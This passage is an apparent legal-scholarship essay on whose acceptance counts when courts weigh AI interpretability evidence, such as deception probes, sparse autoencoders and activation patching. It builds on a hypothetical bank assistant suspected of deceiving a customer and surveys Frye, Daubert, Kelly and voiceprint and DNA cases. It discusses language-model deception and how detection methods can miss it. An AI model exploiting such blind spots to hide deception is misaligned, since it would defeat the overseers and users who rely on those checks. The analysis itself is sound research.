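# Whose acceptance counts: the relevant scientific community for AI interpretability methods

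## The general-acceptance test and the question it leaves open

The general-acceptance test is a rule of American evidence law. It allows expert testimony based on a new scientific technique only if the scientists competent to judge the technique broadly regard it as reliable for its claimed purpose. Lawyers call these scientists the relevant scientific community. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., established the rule in 1923, and some state courts still use it. Federal courts stopped using it as the sole test in 1993, but their judges still consider general acceptance among other factors.

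It is hard to say who makes up the relevant scientific community for AI interpretability methods. These are techniques for explaining a model's behaviour, here mostly from the numbers inside it. The people who know them best are largely their inventors, some of whom work for the companies whose models they examine. A court could consult these people, or it could turn to the much larger community of machine learning researchers, who know how the models work but mostly do not use the methods. It could also look for skeptics and assessors with no stake in the result. These groups may disagree, so the choice among them can decide whether the evidence is admitted.

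### The blood-pressure test of 1923

The general-acceptance test comes from *Frye v. United States* (Van Orsdel, 1923), an appeals court opinion in the case of a man convicted of second-degree murder. The defence had wanted to call a scientist who had given him a "systolic blood pressure deception test", a crude forerunner of the polygraph. The theory was that lying takes effort and telling the truth does not, and that the effort shows in the blood pressure. A liar's pressure should rise as the questions approach sensitive points, while a truthful person's should start high from nerves and then fall. The trial judge refused to admit the testimony, and also refused the defence's offer to run the test in front of the jury.

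The appeal failed. Van Orsdel wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting expert testimony deduced from a well-recognized principle, but that what the expert reasons from must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The blood-pressure test did not yet have that standing "among physiological and psychological authorities".

The court chose a community with those last words. The choice is sensible enough, since physiologists know about blood pressure and psychologists about fear and lying, but the opinion gives no reason for it. Van Orsdel did not explain why people who gave deception tests for a living could not be a field of their own, a question that came back in later polygraph cases. He also did not say how many authorities had to agree, or how the judges knew what the authorities thought. The wording implies that a technique belongs to one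 particular field, which was already doubtful for a test that drew on two.

### Daubert and the judge's own finding

The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, and Rule 702, the rule on expert witnesses, did not mention general acceptance. Courts disagreed for years about whether *Frye* had survived. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the families of two children born with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug. The trial court had excluded the families' experts under *Frye* because animal studies and reanalyses of old data were not generally accepted ways of proving that a drug causes birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Rules had displaced *Frye* and that the trial judge must make sure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable.

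The Court gave judges five things to consider, which the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual written for federal judges, sets out:

- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards and controls govern its use
- how far the scientific community has generally accepted it

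None of the five *Daubert* factors is decisive, and a judge may consider others. Under *Frye*, according to the chapter, a judge could "essentially count heads", but since *Daubert* the judge has had to understand the science well enough to reach a finding. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented on this point, complained that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists".

Federal courts can admit evidence from a method that is not generally accepted. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court looked for opinions based on research done independently of litigation. Failing that, the experts had to point to an objective source showing that they had followed the scientific method as practised by "at least" a "recognized minority of scientists in their field". The court still rejected the families' experts, who had done their work for the lawsuit and published none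 of it. The preference for independent research favours interpretability researchers, who build their tools as part of their ordinary jobs. But it does little to test them, because a researcher can be independent of a lawsuit and still have a career that depends on the method.

The question of which community counts also remains under *Daubert*, most plainly in the general-acceptance factor. It also arises in peer review, because someone has to decide who the peers are, and a specialist workshop and a general machine learning journal would draw their reviewers from different pools.

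*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. The witness, a tire-failure analyst, used his own four-factor test to decide whether a blown tire was defective, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude him. The Court wrote that a judge might usefully ask whether an engineer's method is "generally accepted in the relevant engineering community", or whether others in the trade would recognize a perfume tester's preparation as acceptable. In both examples the people to consult do the same kind of work as the witness, which gives some support for asking practitioners, meaning those who develop or routinely use a method. But according to the National Academies' account of the case, no other tire-failure expert supported the analyst's test, so the Court did not need to consider a whole trade that agrees on a method and is wrong. It did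 suggest asking how often an engineer's method had produced errors, which cannot be determined from the trade's approval.

The federal judiciary has since amended Rule 702 to include much of this. The side offering an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The latest amendment, which took effect on 1 December 2023, added the more-likely-than-not standard to the text because many courts had been leaving doubts about the basis for an expert's opinion to the jury. Under the same amendment, the judge should also find that the expert claims no more than the method can support.

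### The states that kept the older test

State courts follow their own evidence rules. Many have adopted *Daubert* or something close to it, while a minority have kept *Frye* or a local version; New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington have long been among them. California's version comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976). The retired judge Curtis Karnow explains in *Testing the Kelly test* (2026) that the side offering a new technique there must show that its reliability is generally accepted in the relevant scientific community, that the witness who testifies to this is qualified to do so, and that the people who used the technique followed the correct procedures.

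California does not apply the general-acceptance test to all expert testimony. For ordinary expert opinion, the judge decides whether the reasoning is sound and may admit a minority view. The *Kelly* test is for techniques that are new to the law, hard for a layperson to understand, and surrounded by an "aura of infallibility", so that the expert seems merely to report a result. Karnow thinks some party will inevitably argue for applying the test to AI evidence. A number taken from inside a language model would fit the description at least as well if a witness presented it as the model's true state of mind.

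### Three ways of reading a model

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant whether closing a savings account early carries a fee, and the assistant wrongly says it does not. The customer sues, and the case depends on whether the assistant deceived the customer or made a mistake. The bank calls an expert, who testifies that the model's activations show it was not deceiving the customer. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A large language model produces thousands of them at each layer for every word or piece of a word. The expert might have used any of several methods to reach this opinion from those numbers.

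One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. The expert collects and labels passages in which the model is honest or deceptive, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *h*. Training then finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number, and a constant *b*, such that the score *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive passages and low for the honest ones. A standard formula converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. For the bank conversation, the probe might give 0.04, far below the expert's threshold. This shows only that the activations fall on the honest side of a boundary drawn from other examples. To conclude that the model was honest with the customer, the expert has to assume that deception about bank fees produces activations similar to those for deception in the training passages.

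A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Each latent has a direction *d* in the space of activations. The SAE approximates *h* by a constant plus *f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where almost all of the strengths *f* are zero for any given input. In a common design, training penalizes both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, which pushes the network to use few latents at a time. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is most active and try to match it to a human concept. The bank's expert would report that a latent labelled "deception" stayed at zero throughout the conversation. But the label might be wrong, the SAE may have no latent that covers this sort of deception, or the approximation may have lost the relevant part of the signal.

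Activation patching is an experiment on the model, whereas the other two methods only take readings. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and sees how the output changes. Here the expert might run the conversation again with the correct fee schedule in the model's instructions, so that the model answers "yes, there is a fee". The expert then copies the activations at one place from that run into a rerun of the original conversation. If the model's preference for "yes" over "no", on a suitable scale, was −2 in the original, +3 in the corrected run and +2 after the copying, the patch closed four fifths of the gap. The expert argues that the model lacked a fact at that place and answered from what it had, which would make the answer an honest error. The result shows that the copied activations are enough to change the answer, but it does not rule out that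 the model had the fact somewhere else and did not use it.

SAEs and activation patching are typical tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A linear probe is a much more ordinary tool, a kind of classifier that almost anyone trained in machine learning has fitted. The three methods may therefore not all "belong" to the same field in *Frye*'s sense, even when one witness uses them all to support one opinion.

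### The bank's expert before a judge

The bank's expert infers truthfulness from a numerical signal inside the model, much as the witness in *Frye* inferred it from a physical signal inside the person. A judge in a *Frye* or *Kelly* court would ask whether the relevant scientific community accepts the inference. Physiologists can't help with a signal inside a model, and it is not clear which experts should take their place.

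A federal judge could also ask whether anyone has tested the probe on models known to be deceiving, and whether the expert fixed the layer and the threshold before looking at the bank conversation. The error rate needs some care, because a witness who says that there was no deception is relying on the probe not to miss any. Suppose a probe catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A low score then turns up in 20% of deceptive cases and 99% of honest ones, so it cuts the odds of deception to about a fifth of what they were. If the judge had thought deception as likely as not, the chance is still about one in six. The expert could fairly report that the probe's score was below the threshold, but testifying that the model was not deceiving its user looks like the overstatement that the 2023 amendment was meant to stop.

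The Court also noted in a *Daubert* footnote that scientists usually distinguish validity (whether a principle supports what it purports to show) from reliability (whether applying it gives consistent results). A probe will give the same score on the same activations every time, so it is perfectly reliable in this narrow sense. The customer's lawyer would attack its validity, which a judge would need someone else's help to assess.

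### Developers or subject experts

Karnow considers whose help that should be for a related kind of evidence, opinions produced by a generative AI system. Karnow thinks general acceptance more likely has to come from experts in the subject of the opinion, such as medicine, genetics or architecture, than from experts in how AI works. The AI experts know about the system's made-up facts and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they may well be employees of the top AI firms and are "probably not representatives" of the relevant community under *Kelly*. In support, Karnow cites a California DNA case in which the court looked to molecular biology and population genetics.

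Karnow then partly withdraws this. AI developers are the people who work on whether the output can be trusted, in an area Karnow identifies as interpretability, and it "might be odd" to ask only the doctors. But a court might find it enough for the doctors to testify that they use and rely on the system in their work, even though they don't know how it reaches its answers. Karnow leaves open whose acceptance counts, how to poll a community, and whether its acceptance of one model version carries over to the next.

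The retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2026), in *When AI Becomes Evidence*, is stricter about counting use and reliance as acceptance. For face recognition, MacKenzie applies the *Frye* test to the views of researchers in biometrics or computer vision, and treats wide adoption by the police as a separate matter. In a California case that MacKenzie cites, *People v. Carrington* (2018), the prosecution's own expert called the technology "in its infancy" and testified that police did not use it as the sole basis for identifying a suspect. On this view, a profession's daily reliance on a tool need not count as scientific acceptance. That seems the better reading of *Frye*, which was decided on scientific standing. It would weaken Karnow's suggestion about the doctors unless they had also checked the system's answers.

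Both judges are writing about a system's output, whereas the bank's expert is offering a method for reading its internals. This difference matters for Karnow's choice between the developers and the subject experts. When an AI model reads a scan and reports a tumour, pathologists can find out whether it was right, by biopsy or by waiting, without knowing anything about neural networks. No profession outside AI keeps a record of whether a language model was deceiving someone. Researchers can build test cases, for instance by training a model to lie on certain subjects and checking whether the probe detects it, but they are AI researchers themselves. Because the expert's opinion is about the model, Karnow's two groups are nearly the same people. Psychologists and philosophers could still say something about what should count as deceiving, much as psychologists could in 1923.

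MacKenzie's survey covers face recognition, automated transcripts, risk scores, software that flags suspicious behaviour, and enhanced recordings. Neither it nor Karnow's article mentions a ruling on evidence drawn from a model's internals. Anyone arguing about how a court would treat a deception probe therefore has to rely on cases about blood pressure, DNA and face recognition.

### Proposed Rule 707

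The federal judiciary has been drafting a rule on AI evidence, but it is not in force and may never be. *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners* (Uslaner and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original text of the proposed Rule 707. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied had a witness given that evidence, the court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's standards. The rule was meant to keep parties from avoiding those standards by not calling an expert. The proposal led to two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules.

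The committee met on 7 May 2026 and decided not to recommend action for now. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that members had revised the text and wanted technology experts to vet it at their fall meeting, partly to learn whether any rule was necessary. In September, the U.S. Courts (2026) rules report listed Rule 707 only as a matter under continued consideration. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

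Even if adopted, the rule would not apply to the bank's case as described, because a human expert testifies there and Rule 702 applies directly. It would apply if the bank offered a printout of the probe's score without an expert. The revised draft still shows what the committee would have judges examine. Its accompanying note lists "lack of interpretability" among the problems with AI evidence. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome this with an expert who explains how the system was trained and with validation studies that show a low error rate. The note would also have the court consider whether "entities independent of the developer" have evaluated the system, and whether those evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. Furman and colleagues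 were thinking of AI systems in general, but a court could fairly ask the same question about a probe tested only by the laboratory that made it.

### Outside the courtroom

Most decisions based on interpretability evidence will probably never come before a judge. A company may argue that a new model is safe to release partly because probes found no sign of deception, and a regulator, an outside auditor or the company's own board has to decide how much weight to give that evidence. *Frye*, *Kelly* and *Daubert* bind none of them, so the general-acceptance test is useful here only as an analogy. Like a trial judge, these decision-makers usually cannot check the method themselves, so they rely on others who can and have to decide whom to ask.

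The analogy is loose in some respects. A judge must admit or exclude the testimony, usually on the evidence the parties bring, while a safety reviewer can give a method partial weight, ask for another test, or allow a release on conditions. A reviewer's mistake can also affect more people. If a court wrongly trusts the bank's probe, one customer loses a case, but a reviewer who wrongly trusts the same probe may allow a deceptive model to be released to all its users.

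## The case for counting the researchers who build and use the methods

A judge who wants to know whether the bank's probe is reliable could ask the people who train probes. The argument for doing so is that nobody can judge a method well without working knowledge of it, and in a young field hardly anyone except the practitioners has had time to acquire it. Their acceptance is therefore informed, while an outsider's opinion is either a guess or something the outsider picked up from them. If that is right, a court would learn nothing more by polling a wider group.

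### What practitioners know

Working knowledge matters because the methods can fail in ways that don't show in the result. For example, the SAE's "deception" latent stayed at zero throughout the bank conversation. An outsider might ask whether the label was right, but a practitioner would also ask what text the SAE was trained on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that SAEs trained on the general text that a model first learns from mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. If the same is true of deception, the zero may reflect the SAE's training data rather than the model's honesty.

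A practitioner would also want to know how much information the SAE had lost. When researchers replaced some of the activations of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with the approximation from an SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Researchers can predict much of the loss from the original activations, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss certain things. Activation patching can also mislead, because copying activations between runs can put a model into a state that it would never reach on ordinary input. The bank's patch might close four fifths of the gap for that reason alone.

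In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda counts experience with such pitfalls among the main things interpretability researchers have to offer. He is not neutral, since he leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, but the examples above support his view.

The advantage is larger for some questions than for others. Any statistician with a list of correct answers can count the deceptive replies a probe missed, but only someone who has built probes can judge whether the test conversations were enough like the bank's, or whether the probe had learned to detect something else that happened to accompany deception in the training passages.

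### Courts that asked the specialists

American courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In *People v. Williams* (Wagler, 1958), a California appellate court considered the Nalline test, which Oakland authorities used to detect narcotic use. A doctor measured the suspect's pupils against a card of printed dots, injected three milligrams of Nalline, a drug that counteracts opiates, and measured again after at least half an hour. Contracted pupils meant no drug use, unchanged pupils meant mild or moderate use, and dilated pupils meant heavy use. The defendants' pupils had dilated, and they argued that the trial court should not have admitted the result as evidence.

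Three doctors testified for the prosecution that the medical profession had accepted the test. On cross-examination they admitted that most of the profession was unfamiliar with it, and that only the few specialists who dealt with narcotics had accepted it. The court thought this was enough, because the test was accepted by those "who would be expected to be familiar with its use". Wagler added, "In this age of specialization more should not be required."

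This seems right about the doctors who didn't know the test. They had no opinion of it to count, and a court that treated their silence as rejection would keep out every new technique until it became well known. But the defence called no experts, and the prosecution's three had never come across any criticism of the test. The main witness, James Terry, was the medical officer at the county jail and had tried Nalline on about 2,300 people. According to Time's *Drug Detector*, Terry had worked on the test with a narcotics inspector, and the two reported that convictions of addicts in Oakland had risen since they began using it. The court had another reason to admit the evidence, a 1957 state law that let judges order such tests for people on probation.

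The highest court of Massachusetts quoted the California opinion with approval in *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (Hennessey, 1975), a kidnapping and murder case. A police examiner, Ernest Nash, had matched the defendant's voice to a ransom call by listening to recordings and comparing spectrograms, printed graphs of the sound. Hennessey wrote that the general-acceptance test gives "the determinative voice" to those most qualified to assess a method and ensures a reserve of experts who can testify. He conceded that both aims might be at risk when very few people know the field, as with voiceprints, but applied the California standard anyway. In 1989, in *Commonwealth v. Mendes*, the same court described the most qualified people as scientists "most familiar with the method or theory in question".

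Nash and Oscar Tosi, the professor who had run the only large study, made the case for voiceprints in *Commonwealth v. Lykus*. Tosi's 29 examiners made about 35,000 comparisons using 250 speakers. They wrongly matched two voices about 6% of the time and wrongly ruled out a match about 12% of the time. Critics expected more errors outside the laboratory. Hennessey discounted this objection, partly because Tosi and Nash had testified that professional examiners would do better on real cases than the examiners in the study.

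The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described the defence expert's objections in more detail in *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (2008), when it ruled on the defendant's later request for a new trial. Louis Gerstman, a speech scientist who had co-invented the first program to make a computer talk, had testified that only 36 of Tosi's thousands of experiments came close to courtroom conditions, and that the error rate in those was about one in six. The FBI had also made its own voiceprint comparison in 1972, found it inconclusive, and kept the report from the prosecutors. The court upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, but given this history, the 1975 court's trust in two practitioners does not look like a safe model.

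Another reason the bank could not rely very far on *Commonwealth v. Lykus* is that its expert, like the witness in *Frye*, is much closer to a polygraph examiner than to a voiceprint examiner. Massachusetts had been stricter about polygraphs than about voiceprints, and Hennessey explained the difference by what each examiner infers. A voiceprint examiner only compares voices, whereas a polygraph examiner uses bodily measurements to judge credibility, which the machine does not measure.

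The clearest judicial defence of asking practitioners is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *State v. Fenney* (1989). Analysts had used electrophoresis, which separates proteins with an electric current, to compare dried blood on a murder defendant's clothes with the victim's blood. The court held that the relevant experts were "those actually involved with electrophoretic typing of dried bloodstains". Michigan's supreme court had excluded the same kind of evidence after insisting on disinterested witnesses. The Michigan court ignored three prosecution witnesses as mere technicians and listened to three geneticists who were unfamiliar with the test on crime-scene bloodstains. The Minnesota judges thought Michigan's rule was a mistake and said their own state required only experts in the field.

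The one defence witness had never typed dried blood, and the judges doubted that this person was an expert in the field. But the witness agreed with the state's six witnesses that the test was reliable under proper controls, so we don't know what the court would have done with a well-informed outsider who disagreed. Minnesota has kept similar wording since. Commentary published by the Minnesota Legislature quotes a 2002 ruling in which the court asked whether "experts in the field widely share the view" that the results are reliable.

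Few other courts have gone so far. *Out of the Daubert Fire and into the Fryeing Pan?* (Cole 2008), a study of fingerprint evidence, found that some courts had in effect counted only practitioners, most often when admitting voiceprints. Almost none had defended this as a principle, and nearly all the courts that discussed the question preferred a broad community.

The practitioners in these three cases could also find out when they were wrong. Terry had tested non-users as well as addicts, Tosi knew who had spoken, and the blood analysts ran known samples beside the unknown one. Interpretability researchers seldom have such checks. They can build a network around a simple program, so that they know exactly what it computes, and test whether a method recovers the program. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such tests, but these networks are very different from a bank's AI assistant. The acceptance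 of people who can't easily discover their mistakes should carry less weight, however much they know.

### The mechanistic interpretability community

A court looking for practitioners of mechanistic interpretability would find them in a few companies, some universities and several small research organisations. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a review from January 2025, lists 29 authors, who were a fair cross-section of the field at the time. Six worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, three at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind, and one at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Nine were at universities, among them MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. None listed OpenAI as an affiliation, although the field took its name from a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021, some of whom then moved to Anthropic.

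These people know each other well. *Mechanistic?*, a critical history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), identifies the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) as a main way in for newcomers from outside machine learning. It also lists the organisers of two workshops held in 2024. Four of the seven organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, later co-wrote the open-problems review, as did three of the six organisers of a similar series in New England.

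The funding is concentrated too. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. One of these charities is the Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Max Tegmark helped to organise both workshops and write the review. A judge who heard four witnesses from this circle would have fewer than four independent opinions, though small fields often have such close ties, and they don't mean that anyone's judgment is bad.

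The community has no register or licence, so its size depends on who counts as a member, which is disputed. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. It can mean research into the causal mechanisms linking a model's input to its output, or any research on a model's internals. It can also mean the work of a particular community, which formed largely out of concern about the dangers of AI, or all interpretability research. The bank's linear probe would fall outside the strict causal definition, because a probe only finds a correlation. Under the community definition, whether the probe counted would depend on who had trained it.

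Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had been doing similar work for years. They were probing language models for grammatical information by 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, that became one of the most popular in their field. Two groups had used activation patching on neural networks by 2020, but a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a paper published two years later. Some of the earlier researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. One of them, Jacob Andreas, wondered whether the difference between the two kinds of work was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

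Saphra and Wiegreffe more or less agree. They sort papers into the two communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, because the methods overlap too much to tell the communities apart. The communities have since moved closer together, partly because the new label attracts students and grants.

If working knowledge qualifies someone, the older group qualifies too, whether or not its members call themselves mechanistic. They discovered, for instance, that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they worked out baselines for catching this fault. A court should want to hear about such a fault before it trusts the bank's probe.

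Their history also weakens the claim that only insiders could have the knowledge. Until the middle of 2023, the newer community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing it at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one existed. Outsiders lacked the knowledge partly because of where insiders chose to publish, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

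### Self-criticism

Experts' knowledge is of little use to a court if they hide the problems in their field, and interpretability researchers can point out that they disclose theirs. Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in their field. They cite convincing interpretations that turned out to be false, and cases in which different researchers explained the same behaviour in different ways. They add that researchers seldom test their methods against good baselines on tasks they haven't picked to suit the method.

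The review is especially critical of SAEs and their relatives, which were the most popular tools of their kind at the time. Besides the approximation errors, it notes that training an SAE for every layer of a large model is expensive, that latents are not necessarily understandable just because few are used at a time, and that the latent a researcher needs often does not exist. Lee Sharkey, the lead author, had helped to establish SAEs by co-writing one of the papers that introduced them for language models.

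That is good evidence of honesty, with some reservations. A review of open problems is expected to list problems. The review also combines many views and says it may not reflect those of any one author, so a court could not treat it as 29 separate opinions. And some of the criticism was not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had already raised some of the objections to SAEs against probes, such as the lack of evidence that what the tool finds affects the model's behaviour.

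The criticism can also come late. Nanda recalls that the DeepMind team spent the first half of 2024 improving its SAEs on measures it thought mediocre, and says of that period, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". The team made faster progress once it began to ask what the SAEs were good for. A court that polled practitioners in early 2024 would have heard from them before they had asked that question.

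Counting only the practitioners would not always help the side that offers the evidence, provided they are as careful in court as they are in a review. Sharkey and colleagues would treat an explanation of what part of a model does as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A researcher who kept to that standard could not give the opinion the bank needs.

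### Whether a shared goal is enough

The obvious objection is that a group defined by its commitment to a method will nearly always accept that method. Several courts have refused to let practitioners certify their own techniques for this reason. Such acceptance is weak evidence that a method is sound, even if the practitioners know everything about it. Suppose they would accept 95% of sound methods and 90% of unsound ones. A judge who gives a method a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only about 51% on learning that the practitioners accept it. If they would instead accept 80% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones, the judge should raise it to 80%.

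Interpretability researchers can reply that they share a goal, understanding how AI models work, rather than a method. Unlike a polygraph examiner, who needs a new career after losing faith in the polygraph, an interpretability researcher who stops believing in SAEs can start training probes. Something like this happened at Google DeepMind, where Nanda and the team changed their approach after SAEs did worse than simpler tools at detecting known concepts, and kept working on interpretability. Researchers also have a reason to test their rivals' methods, since they can publish a paper if they show that a popular one fails.

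I think this reply is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the court decisions that favour practitioners. The Minnesota court counted the people who typed dried bloodstains, and the California court counted those who could be expected to know the Nalline test. Each defined the community by a single technique. A court that followed them would ask the people who build deception probes about deception probes, and the objection would apply in full. To benefit from the reply, the court has to define the community by the goal, so that researchers who work on SAEs, patching or the older language methods also have a say about the probe. Many of them will never have built a deception probe, so the court loses some of the working knowledge for which it turned to practitioners. Cole describes the same trade-off in general terms, with members of a narrow community knowing more about a claim but being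 more likely to have a stake in it.

Researchers who share a goal may also share assumptions. Linear probes and SAEs both assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this seems to hold for many concepts, but in some models it does not hold for all of them. Two researchers could argue for years about whether probes or SAEs are better and both miss a form of deception that the model does not represent as a direction.

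The community's opinions can also shift together for reasons other than evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda, and that its promising SAE results in 2023 prompted a flurry of similar papers. They also expect that many researchers may leave if people in AI safety lose faith in mechanistic interpretability. A poll taken after those researchers left could show higher acceptance than one taken before, even if nobody had changed their mind.

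For these reasons, a practitioner's rejection of a method is more informative than their acceptance. With the 95% and 90% rates above, acceptance raises the judge's probability that the method is sound from 50% to about 51%, while rejection lowers it to 33%. Acceptance is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would have gained by finding a fault, such as an SAE researcher who tried to break the bank's probe and failed.

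## The case for counting the wider machine learning community

People who train probes for a living would find it hard to reject the method, so their approval is weak evidence that a probe is reliable. Thousands of other machine learning researchers know how language models work without depending on any particular method of interpreting them. If they examined the bank's probe and found it reliable, a judge would have better evidence, because some of them might well have rejected it.

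In *Canavan's Case*, Cowin (2000) turned this idea into a legal rule. Theresa Canavan claimed workers' compensation from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for multiple chemical sensitivity, a condition her doctor had diagnosed but much of the medical profession doubted. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, which had trusted two voiceprint practitioners in 1975, ruled for the hospital because a doctor's "mere assertion" that a method is reliable does not show that it is. It held that anyone relying on general acceptance must define the scientific community broadly enough that "the possibility of disagreement exists".

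The rule requires only that disagreement be possible, so a method can be judged by a broad community and still pass. In 2010 the same court repeated the rule in the case of Paul Shanley, a former priest who was challenging expert evidence about repressed memories. *Repressed Memories in a Controversial Conviction* recounts that the court upheld the evidence anyway and pointed out that no precedent required scientists to agree completely.

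### The voiceprint cases

Voiceprints did much worse when judged by a broad community than by a narrow one. In September 1974 a man raped a woman in Montgomery County, Maryland, and someone who said he was the attacker then called her repeatedly. Police recorded seven calls and arrested James Reed when he went to the bus station locker where she had left $1,000 for the caller. They later made Reed read the caller's words aloud. A Michigan police examiner found the first set of recordings inconclusive, but matched Reed to four of the seven calls using a second set. The examiner had chosen 138 of the caller's 2,162 words to compare, and rated one comparison "excellent".

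The trial judge admitted the match by counting only people who had worked or experimented with voiceprints. He left out the larger field of speech and hearing science, saying, "In that broad community there probably is not acceptance."

Maryland's highest court reversed the decision by four votes to three in *Reed v. State* (1978). Eldridge, writing for the majority, said that the relevant community generally includes everyone with enough scientific training to understand a technique and form a judgment about it. That included speech and hearing scientists who were "competent to make professional judgments concerning experiments undertaken by others". Ignoring their informed opposition would defeat the purpose of the *Frye* test. Smith dissented, objecting to adopting *Frye* at all. Maryland abandoned the test in 2020, but Eldridge's definition is still a useful answer to who should count.

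Scientists in the wider field criticised voiceprints. A defence witness testified that the speech section of the Acoustical Society of America had voted 42–0 against the procedure. A committee of the society had also asked six scientists to evaluate it. They reported in 1970 that the evidence was inadequate, and in 1973, after reading Tosi's large study, that errors increased as the tests came closer to real life. They wanted to know how disguised voices, stress and gaps of weeks between recordings affected the results. Tosi protested that none of the six worked in voice identification, although one had once run a small experiment, but they did not need that experience to see what was missing from his study.

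Eldridge did not exclude practitioners, and one of them, Henry Hollien, was among the harshest critics of voiceprints. Hollien had conducted or directed about six major voiceprint studies, and testified that the technique failed when his group tried it on simulated crimes. Eldridge doubted that voiceprints would have passed even the trial judge's narrow test. By Tosi's own rough count, fewer than ten people outside the profession, not counting the six scientists, had experimented or published on the subject, and they were about evenly split.

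California had reached a similar result two years earlier in *People v. Kelly*, an extortion case. According to the Supreme Court of California, the only expert was Ernest Nash, the examiner from *Lykus*, who testified that people who knew and used voiceprints considered them reliable. The court doubted that a single witness could speak for a whole scientific community. It wrote that a judge would ideally hear from a "typical cross-section" of that community, including any members who opposed or questioned the technique.

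Courts that admitted voiceprints had usually heard from fewer people, as the Massachusetts judges did in *Lykus*. In 1973 Gardner, writing for a California appeals court, found that voiceprints had gained enough acceptance, five years after another panel had excluded them. Eldridge counted this among several early rulings that relied entirely on Tosi and his Michigan associates. He agreed with Benjamin Kaplan, who dissented in *Lykus*, that other scientists had not yet had time to study Tosi's work.

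Cole cites four legal scholars who concluded that the definition of the community decided every voiceprint case. That slightly overstates it, because two federal appeals courts admitted voiceprints without seeming to apply *Frye*, leaving the scientific dispute to cross-examination or the trial judge's discretion. Where courts did apply *Frye*, the outcome closely tracked how they defined the community. When the Massachusetts court admitted voiceprints, it even quoted *United States v. Addison* (1974), a decision that excluded them, on giving "the determinative voice" to the most qualified people.

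The pattern shows that the definition matters, but not which definition is right. The better evidence for the broad definition is that the outsiders worried mainly about errors under realistic conditions, the weakness that later came to light in the *Lykus* case itself.

### Evidence that draws on more than one field

DNA evidence raised a different problem, because it depended on two sciences. Molecular biologists could judge whether a laboratory had matched two samples properly, while population geneticists could judge how rare the matching profile was. In the early 1990s the biologists mostly accepted the technique, but some prominent geneticists attacked the calculations, so each side in a trial had reason to prefer a different group.

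The D.C. Court of Appeals separated the two claims in *United States v. Porter* (1992). It agreed that scientists accepted the FBI's matching procedure but not its way of calculating how rare a match was, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether scientists would accept a more cautious figure. This let the court use each group's knowledge where it applied. A judge could treat the bank's expert the same way, since reading a number from a model and interpreting it as honesty are also separate steps.

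Software can bring yet another field into the relevant community. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too complicated for traditional methods. It compares the probability that the suspect contributed to a mixture with the probability that an unrelated person did. Its main defender was Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that sells it. The company would show the defence the program's 170,000 lines of source code only under severe restrictions.

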